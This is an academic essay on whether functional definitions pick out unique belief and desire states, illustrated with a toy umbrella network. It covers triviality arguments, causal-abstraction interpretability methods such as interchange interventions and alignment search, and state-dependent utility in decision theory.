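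Adding inputs rules out the clock, which would go through the same sequence regardless of the input, but not a system with an input memory, a part that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. Since no two histories lead to the same physical state, we can label each state with whatever state the automaton would be in after that history. So any system with an input memory, a dial and a given dependence of outputs on inputs implements every automaton with the same dependence. Chalmers's example is a device that always outputs 0. If it has an input memory and a dial, it also implements a program that works out whether a number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. He finds this counterintuitive but sees no way to avoid it for automata of this kind.

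This result applies to a language model that can refer back to the whole conversation so far, because such a model has an input memory in Chalmers's sense. Someone could take any story about changing beliefs and desires that predicts the model's actual replies, and label the model's total state after each possible conversation to fit that story. The labels would change as the story requires, even in conversations that never took place.

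Plain automata have another drawback. An automaton with two states, one leading to an umbrella and one not, produces all the umbrella network's behaviour. Chalmers considers the principle that if a simpler automaton can produce a system's behaviour, the system's mental properties come from that automaton and any extra structure is irrelevant. The two-state automaton has no separate belief and desire, so on this principle the network would have neither. More generally, any two automata with the same input-output behaviour implement a common simpler one, so systems that behave alike would be mentally alike. Chalmers says a functionalist who wants to avoid this conclusion must reject either the principle or plain automata.

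### States with separate parts

He proposes replacing them with combinatorial state automata. The state of such an automaton is a list of substates, [S¹, …, Sⁿ], each of which can take finitely many values. The rules specify how each substate's next value depends on the current list and the inputs. A physical system implements the automaton only if each substate corresponds to a distinct physical region and every combination of values, including those that never occur, would lead to the right transition.

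This requirement blocks the simplest use of an input memory. Suppose a system has three parts in states a, b and c, and each part adds the latest input I to its own record, giving aI, bI and cI. The first part's next state then depends only on a and I. The automaton's rules will usually require it to depend on b and c as well, so the labels no longer match the rules when we combine the old state of one part with new states of the others.

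One could repair this by making every part record the states of all the parts, so that each becomes abcI. But the records then triple in length at every step. After 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long, and the system would soon be larger than the known universe. Chalmers concludes that no realistic system could implement a complex automaton in this way. He also thinks such a system should not count as an implementation even in principle. A further condition might exclude it, perhaps that the same mechanism must underlie each transition, but he leaves this open.

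### From six codings to one

Of the six codings that fit the umbrella network's behaviour, only codings 1 and 6 make the belief depend on clouds alone. In coding 1, the intended one, the desire is present when h₂ is 1. In coding 6, the "desire" is present when the two hidden units have the same value.

We could try to exclude coding 6 by setting the hidden units to the values that each coding assigns to a combination of belief and desire, and then observing the output.

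| Belief | Desire | (h₁, h₂) in coding 1 | (h₁, h₂) in coding 6 | Takes umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | no |
| present | absent | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | no |
| absent | present | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | no |
| present | present | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | yes |

Both codings predict every result correctly. Giving the network coding 6's "desire" makes it take an umbrella if it has the belief and makes no difference if it doesn't, as the theory requires. No intervention on the hidden states can rule out coding 6 if the experimenter only checks whether the predicted behaviour follows.

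Considering what comes before the desire does exclude coding 6. Switching on the reward setting switches coding 6's "desire" on when the day is cloudy but off when it is clear. If the second clause of the four-clause theory means that the reward setting produces the desire with or without clouds, the theory excludes coding 6. A weaker clause, that the reward setting makes a difference to the desire, would not exclude it, because changing the reward setting always changes coding 6's "desire" too.

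Chalmers's requirement of separate parts also excludes coding 6. In that coding, the belief depends on h₁ and the "desire" depends on both units, so the two states share h₁. On its own, this requirement would leave codings 1 and 2, because coding 2 also gives each state its own unit, but with the roles swapped. Of these two, only coding 1 makes the belief depend on clouds alone.

Chalmers explains that the separate parts are essential because, without them, anything that implemented an automaton as a sequence of whole states would also implement the version with substates. One could define each substate as the disjunction of all the whole states that include it. The "desire" of coding 6 is such a disjunction, (0, 0) or (1, 1). A corresponding theorem holds for neural networks if one may regroup their activations in any way.

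### Do desires have well-known causes?

Coding 6 matters because not every theory of the mind includes a clause about what produces each desire. Common-sense psychology includes many claims about what produces beliefs. People come to believe that it is raining because they see rain, hear it on the roof or read a forecast, and they infer further beliefs from those they have. Accounts of desire focus more on what it leads people to do, given their beliefs. The proposals about desire in the opening section all took this form.

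Other mental states can cause a desire, as Block notes in *Troubles with Functionalism*, so the theory can describe many desires partly by what produces them. For example, someone who wants to stay dry and believes that umbrellas keep people dry will come to want an umbrella.

A basic desire is for something wanted for its own sake, so it doesn't come from another desire in this way. Some basic desires still have familiar causes, as when going without water makes people thirsty. But there is no similar platitude about what makes people want fairness or want to be remembered. Upbringing and temperament may play a part, but they produce different desires in different people. So common-sense psychology does seem to include less about the causes of basic desires than about those of beliefs, at least outside the bodily cases. This is a judgement about which platitudes people share, and a longer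 list might change it.

If the judgement is right, a role-based definition will tend to constrain desires less than beliefs. But the umbrella network shows that the problem can also arise for beliefs. If we keep the clause about the reward setting and drop the one about clouds, codings 1 and 3 remain, and the belief, rather than the desire, has a rival candidate.

Adding effects to the theory can make up for missing causes. Suppose the network also asks for a dry seat whenever h₂ is 1, and the theory adds that the desire to stay dry causes this request with or without the belief that it will rain. Coding 6 then fails, because at (0, 1) the network asks for a dry seat while the coding's "desire" is absent. But if the desire has effects only in combination with one belief, the umbrella problem returns.

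The toy network is also an unusually easy case because one of its inputs switches the desire on and off. A trained network may pursue the same goal in every situation because of the connection strengths it learned. In that case, no change in its inputs turns the desire on, and a clause about the desire's causes would have to refer to its training.

### The bucket that sells drinks

Even a theory with many causal clauses faces an argument that Peter Godfrey-Smith published in 2009. In *Online Papers*, he describes his subject as arguments that a functional description either applies trivially to any complex system or only describes behaviour. His own version depends on the transducer layer, the part of a system that connects it to its surroundings, such as the retina in a human.

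Schiller describes the example in detail in *The Swapping Constraint*. A drink costs 15 cents, and a machine accepts 5-cent and 10-cent coins. It needs three inner states, for holding no money, 5 cents and 10 cents. If it holds 10 cents and receives another 10, for instance, it gives a drink and 5 cents change and goes back to holding nothing.

Now we replace the inside of the machine with a bucket of water and let the coins fall in. Each coin puts the water in a new physical state, with unique ripples that also depend on which coins fell earlier. There are 15 possible histories of up to three coins, including the one with no coins, so there are 15 water states to sort into the machine's three states. We match each water state to the state the machine should be in after that history. An output device then detects the ripples and gives nothing, a drink, or a drink with change.

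The designer of this output device would need to know an enormous amount about how the bucket responds to coins. But once the device is in place, the machine gives the right result for every sequence of coins within the period, including sequences nobody inserts. The counterfactuals that fail for Putnam's rock therefore hold for the bucket. Godfrey-Smith claims that changing only the transducer layer could likewise give any sufficiently complex system the functional profile of an intelligent agent.

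This is uncomfortable for functionalists because the water seems to contribute so little. It stores a record of the coins, like Chalmers's input memory, and the output device does the sorting. Schiller adds that Godfrey-Smith has an argument of almost the same structure against combinatorial state automata. One could block that argument by requiring every physical state that realizes a value of one part to work properly with every physical state that realizes any value of the other parts. Godfrey-Smith thinks this requirement is too strong, because a system that ages would have to behave properly even with one part in a youthful condition and the rest in old age.

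Someone studying a trained network can partly set aside the bucket example, because the network already has input and output layers, and replacing them would produce a different system. But if the network already behaves as the theory requires, a rival assignment can use the existing layers, as long as the inner states record the network's history and can be grouped in any way that fits the theory.

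### Restricting how states may be grouped

Most replies restrict this freedom. Chalmers does so by requiring separate parts, but he admits that this requirement may be too strong. A computer with virtual memory, for instance, stores a component's value wherever there is free space, so the component has no fixed region. He suggests that a weaker kind of independence might be enough, but does not settle on one. In a later discussion that Schiller quotes, he says that requiring separate regions also rules out "some reasonable implementations".

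A variant of the umbrella network shows how this can happen. One hidden unit holds the sum of the two inputs, and the other holds the clouds input minus the reward input. The output unit adds the sum to a fifth of the difference and takes an umbrella if the total is above 1.5. The totals for the four situations are 0, 1.2, 0.8 and 2, so the network behaves as before. But we now need both units to tell whether there are clouds, and both to tell whether dryness earns a reward. None of the six codings gives the belief and the desire a unit each, so the intended coding fails along with its rivals. The only one of these states with its own unit is the gerrymandered "desire" of coding 6, which is present exactly when the difference is 0. We could treat directions in activation space as parts, but we would then have to say which directions qualify.

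According to Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Godfrey-Smith suggested also requiring that substates correspond to independent parts and that the detailed physical states grouped together resemble each other. The bucket fails the second requirement, since the ripples that count as one output need have nothing in common. But these requirements make the functional description depend on the physical one, and its independence was much of its attraction for functionalists. Chalmers doubted that any objective line between natural and unnatural states could rule out cases like the bucket.

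To specify how similar the states must be, Schiller proposes that two physical states count as the same computational state only if swapping them would not change the pattern of later states and outputs. Two similar logic gates in a computer pass this test, but two states of the water in the bucket fail it, because swapping them would change the ripples and someone would have to rebuild the output device. Schiller has to forbid such rebuilding, or the bucket would pass too. He also limits the test to states within one system, since nobody could swap the parts of a silicon computer with those of a computer made of tin cans and string. The test doesn't help with coding 6, which matches each combination of belief and desire with a single joint hidden state, so there is nothing to swap.

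Matthias Scheutz proposed in 2001 to take the grouping from an established physical theory, such as circuit theory. A computer engineer can choose the theory that suits the machine's purpose. Shagrir objects that a functionalist can't, because a functionalist has to choose without assuming which things have minds or what their states mean. Units and connections are an obvious choice for describing a neural network, but a functionalist who defends that choice by pointing out that it puts the beliefs in the right place has assumed where the beliefs are, which the definition was supposed to determine.

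Even natural ways of grouping physical states can leave more than one answer about what a system computes. Shagrir describes a circuit with two input channels that emits 5 to 10 volts if both inputs are above 5, under 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5, and something in between otherwise. If we count only voltages above 5 as a 1, the circuit outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If we count anything above 2.5 as a 1, it outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. Both readings apply a single voltage threshold consistently, and both meet Chalmers's conditions. Shagrir argues that one could combine such circuits into much larger systems that each implement two equally complex automata at once.

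These readings also relabel the inputs and outputs, so one might exclude them by specifying inputs and outputs physically. Shagrir replies that a robot with metal arms could then never share a computational state with a person whose arms are flesh, and so, on this view, could never share a mental state with them either. Lewis's definitions avoid this difficulty because "taking an umbrella" is part of the old vocabulary and applies to metal and flesh alike. But his definitions require that we can say what counts as taking an umbrella without already knowing what the network believes or wants.

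Curtis-Trudel, in *Computation in Context*, lists many proposed restrictions, including causal, mechanistic and pragmatic ones, and finds that none has clearly won. He suggests that a system implements a computation only relative to a way of labelling its states, and that the context can give us good reasons to use one labelling over another. He compares this with Frege's example of a pile of playing cards, which is 52 if we count cards and one if we count packs. The count is a matter of fact once we have said what to count. Applying this to belief and desire would change Lewis's method substantially, because his uniqueness clause doesn't mention labellings and would have to be rewritten to include one. Two investigators with different labellings could then pick out different states of the same network as its belief that it will rain, and both be right.

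## Searching a trained network for states that fill the roles

To test whether some of a trained network's states play certain causal roles, interpretability researchers write the roles as a simple algorithm and propose which parts of the network correspond to the algorithm's variables. They then change those parts and check whether the network responds as the algorithm predicts. If it always does, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

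This comes close to checking whether the network satisfies a Ramsified definition. The researcher intervenes on the network, so "causes" keeps its ordinary meaning. The interventions can also produce combinations of states that never occur in normal use, so they test counterfactuals of the kind that Putnam's rock fails to satisfy.

### Swapping a variable between two inputs

For the umbrella network, the algorithm has three rules:

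1. Set B to 1 if there are clouds, and to 0 otherwise.
2. Set D to 1 if staying dry earns a reward, and to 0 otherwise.
3. Take an umbrella if B and D are both 1.

Suppose our hypothesis is that h₁ corresponds to B and h₂ to D. We test it with two inputs. The base input has a reward but no clouds, which puts the hidden units at (0, 1). The source input has clouds but no reward, which puts them at (1, 0). We run the algorithm on the base input but give B its value from the source input. B and D are then both 1, so the algorithm takes an umbrella. Next, we run the network on the base input but set h₁ to its value from the source input. The hidden units are then at (1, 1), and the network also takes an umbrella.

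Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the proportion of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. The umbrella network has four possible base inputs and four possible source inputs, so there are 16 swaps for each variable. The table gives the number of matches for three of the earlier codings.

| Coding | Belief present when | Desire present when | Matches when B is swapped | Matches when D is swapped |
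|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h₁ = 1 | h₂ = 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | h₂ = 1 | h₁ = 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | h₁ = 1 | h₁ = h₂ | 12 | 12 |

Coding 2 reverses the two roles but still gets 62.5% of the swaps right. In nine of its ten matches, the algorithm and the network both give their usual output, which is to leave the umbrella at home. An alignment can therefore be quite wrong and still have an IIA well above zero.

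Coding 6 passed when we set its states directly, but it fails here because the algorithm computes D from the reward setting in the source input. Interchange interventions therefore test what produces a state as well as what the state does.

### Alignment maps

In the earlier variant of the umbrella network, one hidden unit holds the sum of the clouds and reward inputs, and the other holds the clouds input minus the reward input, so there is no unit for B or for D. But adding the two hidden values gives twice the clouds input, and subtracting the second from the first gives twice the reward input. So if we describe the activations using this sum and difference as coordinates, one coordinate corresponds to the belief and the other to the desire.

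An alignment map is an invertible function that redescribes a layer's activations in new coordinates. To test a variable, we run the network on a base input and a source input and convert the layer's two activations to the new coordinates. We then replace the base input's coordinates for that variable with the source input's, convert the result back to an ordinary activation, and run the rest of the network from there. Because the map is invertible, converting an activation to the new coordinates and back without swapping anything leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

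Chalmers requires each variable to have its own physical region, which is a problem if every unit contributes to a variable. Alignment maps offer one solution by giving each variable its own coordinate in a redescription of the network's activity. But we still have to say which redescriptions we allow.

Atticus Geiger and others developed distributed alignment search, a method that finds these maps automatically. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many of the new coordinates each variable gets. A computer then gradually adjusts the map so that the network's output after a swap matches the algorithm's as often as possible. The researcher measures IIA on pairs of inputs that were not used to adjust the map. The original method considers only linear maps, which in practice rotate or reflect the axes of the activation space. A non-linear map can bend the space or rearrange its regions.

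### Entering a psychological theory as the algorithm

A Ramsified theory is fairly easy to turn into such an algorithm. The old terms for inputs and behaviour become the input and output variables, the new terms become inner variables, and the clauses become rules for calculating one variable from others. The theory's opening phrase, "there are states x and y such that", becomes "there is an alignment map such that".

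Common-sense platitudes about the mind are mostly about what tends to cause what, but an algorithm needs a value for every variable in every situation. If no platitude covers what produces some desire, whoever writes the algorithm has to make up a rule. Lewis allowed a few of the platitudes to be false. Accepting an IIA below 100% also allows for errors, but these are failed swaps rather than false platitudes. A network could violate one platitude every time it applies and still have a high IIA if few of the test inputs involve it.

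The old vocabulary also loses some of its meaning. "Clouds" refers to the weather, but a language model receives text, so an algorithm for a language model begins with words about clouds and ends with words about umbrellas. A swap does not test whether those words are connected to the weather.

Beliefs and desires can influence each other, whereas the algorithms in this research usually contain no loops. Using a separate variable for each state at each moment avoids the need for loops. IIA compares only final outputs, so it tests the links between inner states indirectly. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) defines a stricter form of abstraction, in which each of the algorithm's mechanisms must correspond to mechanisms in the lower-level system.

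Distributed alignment search's most important omission is the clause that says exactly one set of states fits the roles. The method looks for one map that works and does not check whether others would work equally well. At best, it supports Lewis's weak reduction premise, that these states fill the roles, but not the strong premise that nothing else does.

### Why unrestricted maps fit every algorithm

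The definition of causal abstraction does not require the alignment map to be simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow every invertible map, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could put them in a list, even an endless one. This is true of text and digital images.
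2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation that makes the network produce it without a tie.
4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the correct answer for every input.

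The umbrella network can show why the theorem holds. One algorithm has a single inner variable, V, which is 1 when the clouds and reward inputs have the same value. The algorithm takes an umbrella if V is 1 and there are clouds, and it always gives the right answer. V is the "desire" of coding 6.

We first give new coordinates to the four activations that the network ordinarily reaches. (0, 0) becomes (1, 1), (1, 0) becomes (2, 2), (0, 1) becomes (3, 3), and (1, 1) becomes (4, 4). The first coordinate stands for V and the second is spare. Either coordinate alone identifies the input, so the first is enough to determine V.

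Now suppose the base input has clouds but no reward, with new coordinates (2, 2), and the source input has neither clouds nor a reward, with new coordinates (1, 1). V is 1 on the source input and there are clouds in the base input, so the algorithm takes an umbrella after the swap. The swap produces (1, 2) in the new coordinates. No ordinary input leads to this point, so we can choose which activation it converts back to. We choose one that makes the network take an umbrella, such as h₁ = 5 and h₂ = 5. If the algorithm left the umbrella at home after a swap, we would choose hidden values that add up to less than 1.5.

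There are only 12 of these mixed points and unlimited unused activations on either side of the threshold, so we can give each mixed point its own activation that produces the right behaviour. After we extend the map to the rest of the plane, the algorithm has an IIA of 100%.

The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer, using the spare coordinates to record the input and any earlier swaps. A countable set of inputs can produce only countably many mixed points, but the activations that lead to a given output fill a continuous region with uncountably many points, so there are always unused points to choose from.

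A perfect IIA means very little here because whoever constructs the map has to work out the algorithm's answer to every swap in advance, then match each swap to an activation that gives that answer. The network does little more than the water in Godfrey-Smith's bucket did, since it only has to keep a record of the input and have some way of producing each output.

Sutter and colleagues consider their assumptions reasonable but acknowledge possible exceptions, such as common network operations that discard information. They prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers (the type of network used for most language models) almost surely keep different inputs apart before training. The main proof also assumes that activations have unlimited precision, so that one coordinate can have a different value for each of infinitely many inputs. A 16-bit number has at most 65,536 possible values, so on a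 real computer the construction would often need several coordinates for each variable and could cover only finitely many inputs.

### Finding the maps in practice

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of different complexity and measured their IIA. For the non-linear maps, they used a reversible neural network, which always has an inverse and can be made more flexible with more layers or units.

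In their first task, a small network receives four short lists of numbers. It has to decide whether the first two are equal, whether the last two are equal, and whether those two answers agree. The researchers tried three algorithms. One calculates both equalities and then compares them. Another calculates only the first equality and then the answer. The third copies the first list into an inner variable and then calculates the answer.

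With linear maps, the two algorithms that calculate equalities fitted much less well in the network's third layer than in earlier ones, but with non-linear maps both fitted almost perfectly in every layer. So only the linear maps gave apparent evidence that the network works out the equalities early and that they are harder to find later on.

The algorithm that copies the first list stayed at around 50% with every kind of map tested, which is about chance for a yes-or-no question. Further experiments suggested that the non-linear map was too small, since the hidden units seemed to contain the information about the first list. The result shows that a flexible map of a particular size will not fit everything, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem sets no limit on a map's complexity. But if the map's size explains the failure, the low score is only weak evidence about whether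 the network uses that algorithm.

The researchers also tested untrained networks with random connection strengths. The most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80% for the algorithm that calculates both equalities. The theorem doesn't apply to these networks because they don't solve the task. The maps probably reached this score by learning to do part of the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues suspect that this can happen even with linear maps, which in some cases had a higher IIA than the network's own accuracy.

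The second task used language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. For example, if a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm records the order of the names in its one inner variable and uses that order to choose the answer.

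Of the models the researchers tested, only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million adjustable numbers, learned to do this. Yet with non-linear maps, the algorithm aligned almost perfectly with untrained models of every size. The fit was worse for the smaller models after training. The researchers suggest that training had made those models' activations less varied, so the necessary information was harder to extract with the map.

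Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model through training. The most complex map, which had eight layers, fitted almost perfectly at every stage, even before training, although the model began to learn the task only at around step 3,000. Linear maps approached a perfect fit only once the model was fully trained. The fit of simpler maps thus followed the model's ability more closely, but the researchers say they cannot formally justify taking this as evidence that the model represents the variable linearly.

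These maps worked on sentences that were not in their training data, so they had not simply memorized individual sentences. But a map trained on one set of names had low IIA when tested on a separate set. It had probably learned how activations for particular names needed to change, rather than how the model keeps track of names in general. A supposed belief representation that failed in the same way would be poor evidence that we had found the state the model uses whenever it has that belief.

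### Counting explanations of a very small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether avoiding elaborate maps leaves a single answer, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. The first example had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be calculated from simpler logical operations in several ways. For example, one can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first".

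The researchers looked for explanations in two ways. First, they searched for circuits, which are parts of a network that give the same answers as the whole when everything else is removed. They found 85 that matched the whole network perfectly. They then interpreted the units in each circuit as logic gates, in every way consistent with the units' activations. Each circuit had 535.8 interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500. This count treats two interpretations as the same if they differ only in which value stands for 0 and which for 1. It also leaves out interpretations that spread a gate across several units.

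The second method started with an algorithm and searched for places in the network where it fitted. The researchers tried two algorithms and found 159 minimal mappings with an IIA of 100%, meaning that they did not count a mapping separately if it was just a narrower version of another. Both algorithms had at least one perfect mapping, so the network's behaviour under intervention didn't settle which algorithm it used or where.

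The mappings in these alternatives assigned values to individual units or groups of units, without first passing the activations through another neural network as Sutter and colleagues did. Forbidding complicated alignment maps therefore may not be enough to leave a unique answer.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the number of units in each hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings from 8 to 3,700. These figures exclude networks in which the search found no explanation. The circuit figures are probably too low, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

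By contrast, training a network to do more tasks at once reduced the number of explanations for each task. Méloux and colleagues kept three units in each hidden layer and trained networks to compute between one and six logical functions of the same two inputs. With both methods, the number of explanations for each function fell significantly as they added functions, up to four, but they found no statistically significant change beyond that. This fits the earlier count of codings, where a wider range of behaviour left fewer possibilities, and gives some reason to expect that a network with many abilities has fewer rival explanations for each ability.

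It is unclear how far these results apply to large models. The small networks compute only one logical function of two inputs. A language model has to use the same units for other tasks too, and most of the explanations that fit a small network might be incompatible with those tasks. The researchers acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from language models. They also trained a somewhat larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the computation in its last few layers. They could not search its earlier layers, but if those contain even one working circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. However, this result is about circuits, and it comes from only one network trained on a fairly easy task.

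### Should we restrict the permitted maps?

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) reply to the theorem in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* by distinguishing between implementing an algorithm and using one to explain behaviour. On their account, a system implements an algorithm relative to a class of permitted maps. They accept that if we permit every map, nearly every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, but they don't think this makes the notion of implementation useless.

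Their example uses the same equality task as Sutter and colleagues. In the obvious circuit for this task, one variable records whether the first pair match, another records whether the second pair match, and the output compares them. In an alternative circuit, one variable records whether the first pair match and the other contains the final answer, which the output copies. Neither variable in the alternative circuit records whether the second pair match, but the two variables are equal exactly when the second pair match, so a suitable map turns this circuit into the obvious one.

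Changing one of the obvious circuit's variables inside the alternative circuit can be complicated. To make the alternative circuit behave as though the first pair matched, whatever the input, we have to fix its first variable and rewire its second so that it depends only on the second pair. This still gives us complete control. Geiger and colleagues argue that if we only want to know what would happen under the interventions the algorithm describes, the alternative circuit implements the obvious algorithm as well as anything could. They suggest reading the theorem as a method for controlling a network through any algorithm we like.

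But we usually want an explanation to tell us more than that, such as what a network will do with unfamiliar inputs or how it will change with further training. If a child can compare pairs of shapes and faces because she has a general way of telling whether things match, we would expect that she could compare arrows too, as long as she can tell up from down. An algorithm will support predictions like this only if the new inputs affect the right internal states. Geiger and colleagues therefore want to restrict the permitted maps when the aim is explanation, so that the variables correspond to things the system itself uses.

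This seems a good reason to distrust the maps in the proof, and it fits the failure on new names. Geiger and colleagues also say that Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty learning the maps they had proved to exist. That is true for the algorithm that copies the first list, but for the other algorithms Sutter and colleagues learned almost perfect maps, even in some untrained models. So difficulty in finding a map can't be the only thing that makes it a bad explanation.

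The reply also gives no rule for which maps to permit. Geiger and colleagues expect the answer to vary with the kind of system and task. Researchers usually choose linear maps, but whether that choice is right depends on evidence about how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues describe a dilemma: if we permit only linear maps, we may miss states that the network encodes in some other way, but if we remove the restriction, we have no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Someone looking for a belief faces the same choice, and Lewis's uniqueness clause could be true with one class of maps and false with another.

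### Rival algorithms or rival beliefs and desires?

The algorithms in these experiments compared lists, kept track of names and combined bits. None had a variable for a belief or a desire in anything like the ordinary sense. To see what the experiments imply about beliefs and desires, we have to distinguish finding one algorithm in several places from finding several algorithms in one network.

Finding one algorithm in several places is a direct problem for Lewis's uniqueness clause. Since the XOR network had 159 perfect mappings for two algorithms, at least one algorithm must have had 80 or more. If a psychological theory could likewise be mapped onto a network in several places, more than one set of states would satisfy it.

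These rival mappings would still assign the network the same beliefs whenever it runs normally. The algorithm fixes the value of B for every input, and any mapping that makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network has to give B that value. Some mappings might pick out the same information at different stages, as one layer passes it on to the next. The mappings would differ in where they locate the belief, and perhaps in what they imply the network would believe if someone forced its units into unusual states. These differences matter to someone who wants to alter the belief, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the network has it.

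Rival algorithms can disagree in ordinary cases too. On a clear day without a reward, the network has the desire to stay dry according to coding 6 but not according to coding 1. Each coding's algorithm predicts the network's behaviour perfectly. But the four-clause theory excludes coding 6 as a candidate for the desire, so that coding's algorithm is only another way to describe the calculation.

The possibility of error makes it harder to choose between algorithms. Suppose a network that compares pairs treats one mismatched pair as a match. We could say that it uses the obvious algorithm, whose variable is 1 only for matching pairs, and has a false belief about that pair. We could also say that it uses an algorithm whose variable is 1 for matching pairs and for this exception. The second algorithm fits the network better, and under it the network has made no mistake about what the variable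 represents. Geiger and colleagues argue that to attribute errors at all, we sometimes have to prefer a less accurate algorithm, perhaps because it is simpler. The theorem doesn't help here, since it assumes that the network always gives the right answer.

Rival algorithms become rival beliefs and desires if the psychological theory is loose enough to include more than one of them. If we drop the clause about what causes the desire to stay dry, the algorithms for codings 1 and 6 are both versions of the theory that fill in the missing rule differently. With unrestricted maps, the theorem implies that every version that predicts the right behaviour aligns perfectly with any network that meets the five assumptions. So to conclude that a network has rival beliefs and desires, we would also need to show that common-sense psychology allows two versions that ascribe different beliefs and desires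 but predict the same behaviour. The experiments on lists, names and logic gates do not show this.

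## Different beliefs and desires that produce the same behaviour

Two versions of common-sense psychology can ascribe different beliefs and desires and still predict the same behaviour. Such versions are easy to construct when beliefs and desires come in degrees, as they do in decision theory. A degree of belief is a probability, and a utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

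Suppose a more sophisticated umbrella network always chooses in this way. Here are two accounts of what it believes and wants one morning:

| | 60% assignment | 30% assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Utility of taking the umbrella, if it rains | 5 | 10 |
| Utility of taking the umbrella, if it stays dry | 3.5 | 2 |
| Utility of leaving it, if it rains | 0 | 0 |
| Utility of leaving it, if it stays dry | 7 | 4 |
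| Expected utility of taking it | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Expected utility of leaving it | 2.8 | 2.8 |

For taking the umbrella, the sums are 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 4.4 and 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. On the 60% assignment, the network thinks rain is likely, while on the 30% assignment it thinks rain is unlikely but cares much more about having an umbrella if it rains. The two assignments differ in what the network believes, whereas many of the rival mappings in small networks differed only in where a state was.

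One can construct such a rival for any probabilities. Let p(s) be the original probability of a state of the world s, such as rain, and let q(s) be any other set of probabilities that gives no state zero. The rival multiplies every utility in s by p(s)/q(s), so q(s) cancels out of the new expected utility, which equals the original. Here the multipliers are 0.6/0.3 = 2 for rain and 0.4/0.7 = 4/7 for dry weather.

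Further evidence about the weather doesn't distinguish the two assignments. The odds of rain are 3 to 2 on the 60% assignment and 3 to 7 on the 30% assignment, and a darker sky that doubles one set of odds also doubles the other. The expected utilities on the two assignments are then no longer equal, but they remain proportional, so both assignments still predict the same choices by the network.

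### Does a prize have the same value in all weathers?

Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms for rational choice seem to solve the problem. If an agent's choices satisfy them, only one set of probabilities represents those choices, assuming state-independence, which means that each outcome has the same utility in every state of the world.

We can't tell from the table whether the assumption holds, because each outcome in it occurs in only one kind of weather. We need something the network could get in either, such as a prize. If the prize is worth 1 in all weathers on the 60% assignment, it is worth 2 in the rain and 4/7 in dry weather on the 30% assignment. Suppose the network can bet on either rain or dry weather, and wins the prize if it is right. Both assignments predict that it will bet on rain, because the expected utility is 0.6 for that bet and 0.4 for the other. On the 30% assignment, it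 bets on rain even though it thinks rain is unlikely. State-independence excludes that assignment because the prize's value changes with the weather.

The network's choices can't justify the assumption, though. As Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, the rescaled assignment satisfies all the same axioms, so no choice covered by them is evidence against it. Baccelli adapts an example in which two currencies trade one for one if some event happens, but a unit of currency A buys only half a unit of currency B if it doesn't. An agent is indifferent between winning a unit of A if the event happens and winning a unit of A if it doesn't. If A has the same value in both cases, the event has probability 1/2. If B has the same value in both cases, A is worth half as much when the event doesn't happen, so the probability must be 1/3. State-independence requires us to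 treat some currency's value as constant but doesn't specify which.

Describing outcomes more fully does not save the assumption. If a prize is worth more in the rain because it is a raincoat, we can count "a raincoat on a wet day" and "a raincoat on a dry day" as different outcomes, but then neither can occur in both kinds of weather, so we cannot compare its value across them. A better defence is that it would be strange for a prize unconnected with the weather to be worth three and a half times as much in the rain. This seems a good reason to prefer the 60% assignment, and a functionalist could include it among the platitudes. It is still a judgement about which desires make sense, and it is little help with things whose value plausibly does depend on the weather, such as umbrellas.

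We can learn more from an agent's choices if the agent can influence which state of the world comes about. Suppose "rain" means rain during a walk, and the network can decide when to go. If the prize is for a wet walk, it picks an hour when rain has probability 0.6, and if the prize is for a dry walk, it picks an hour when rain has probability 0.2. The rival assignment multiplies utilities by 2 for rain and 4/7 for no rain, so it has to divide the probabilities by the same numbers. For the wetter hour, that gives 0.3 and 0.7, which add up to 1. For the drier hour, it gives 0.1 and 1.4, which can't be probabilities because 1.4 is greater than 1.

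Baccelli proves that no rival of this kind exists if the agent's influence over the state of the world gives it at least as many sets of probabilities as there are states, with none a weighted sum of the others. The proof assumes that the way utilities vary with the state doesn't depend on the act. It also assumes that influencing the state either doesn't reduce the agent's utility or always reduces it by the same amount.

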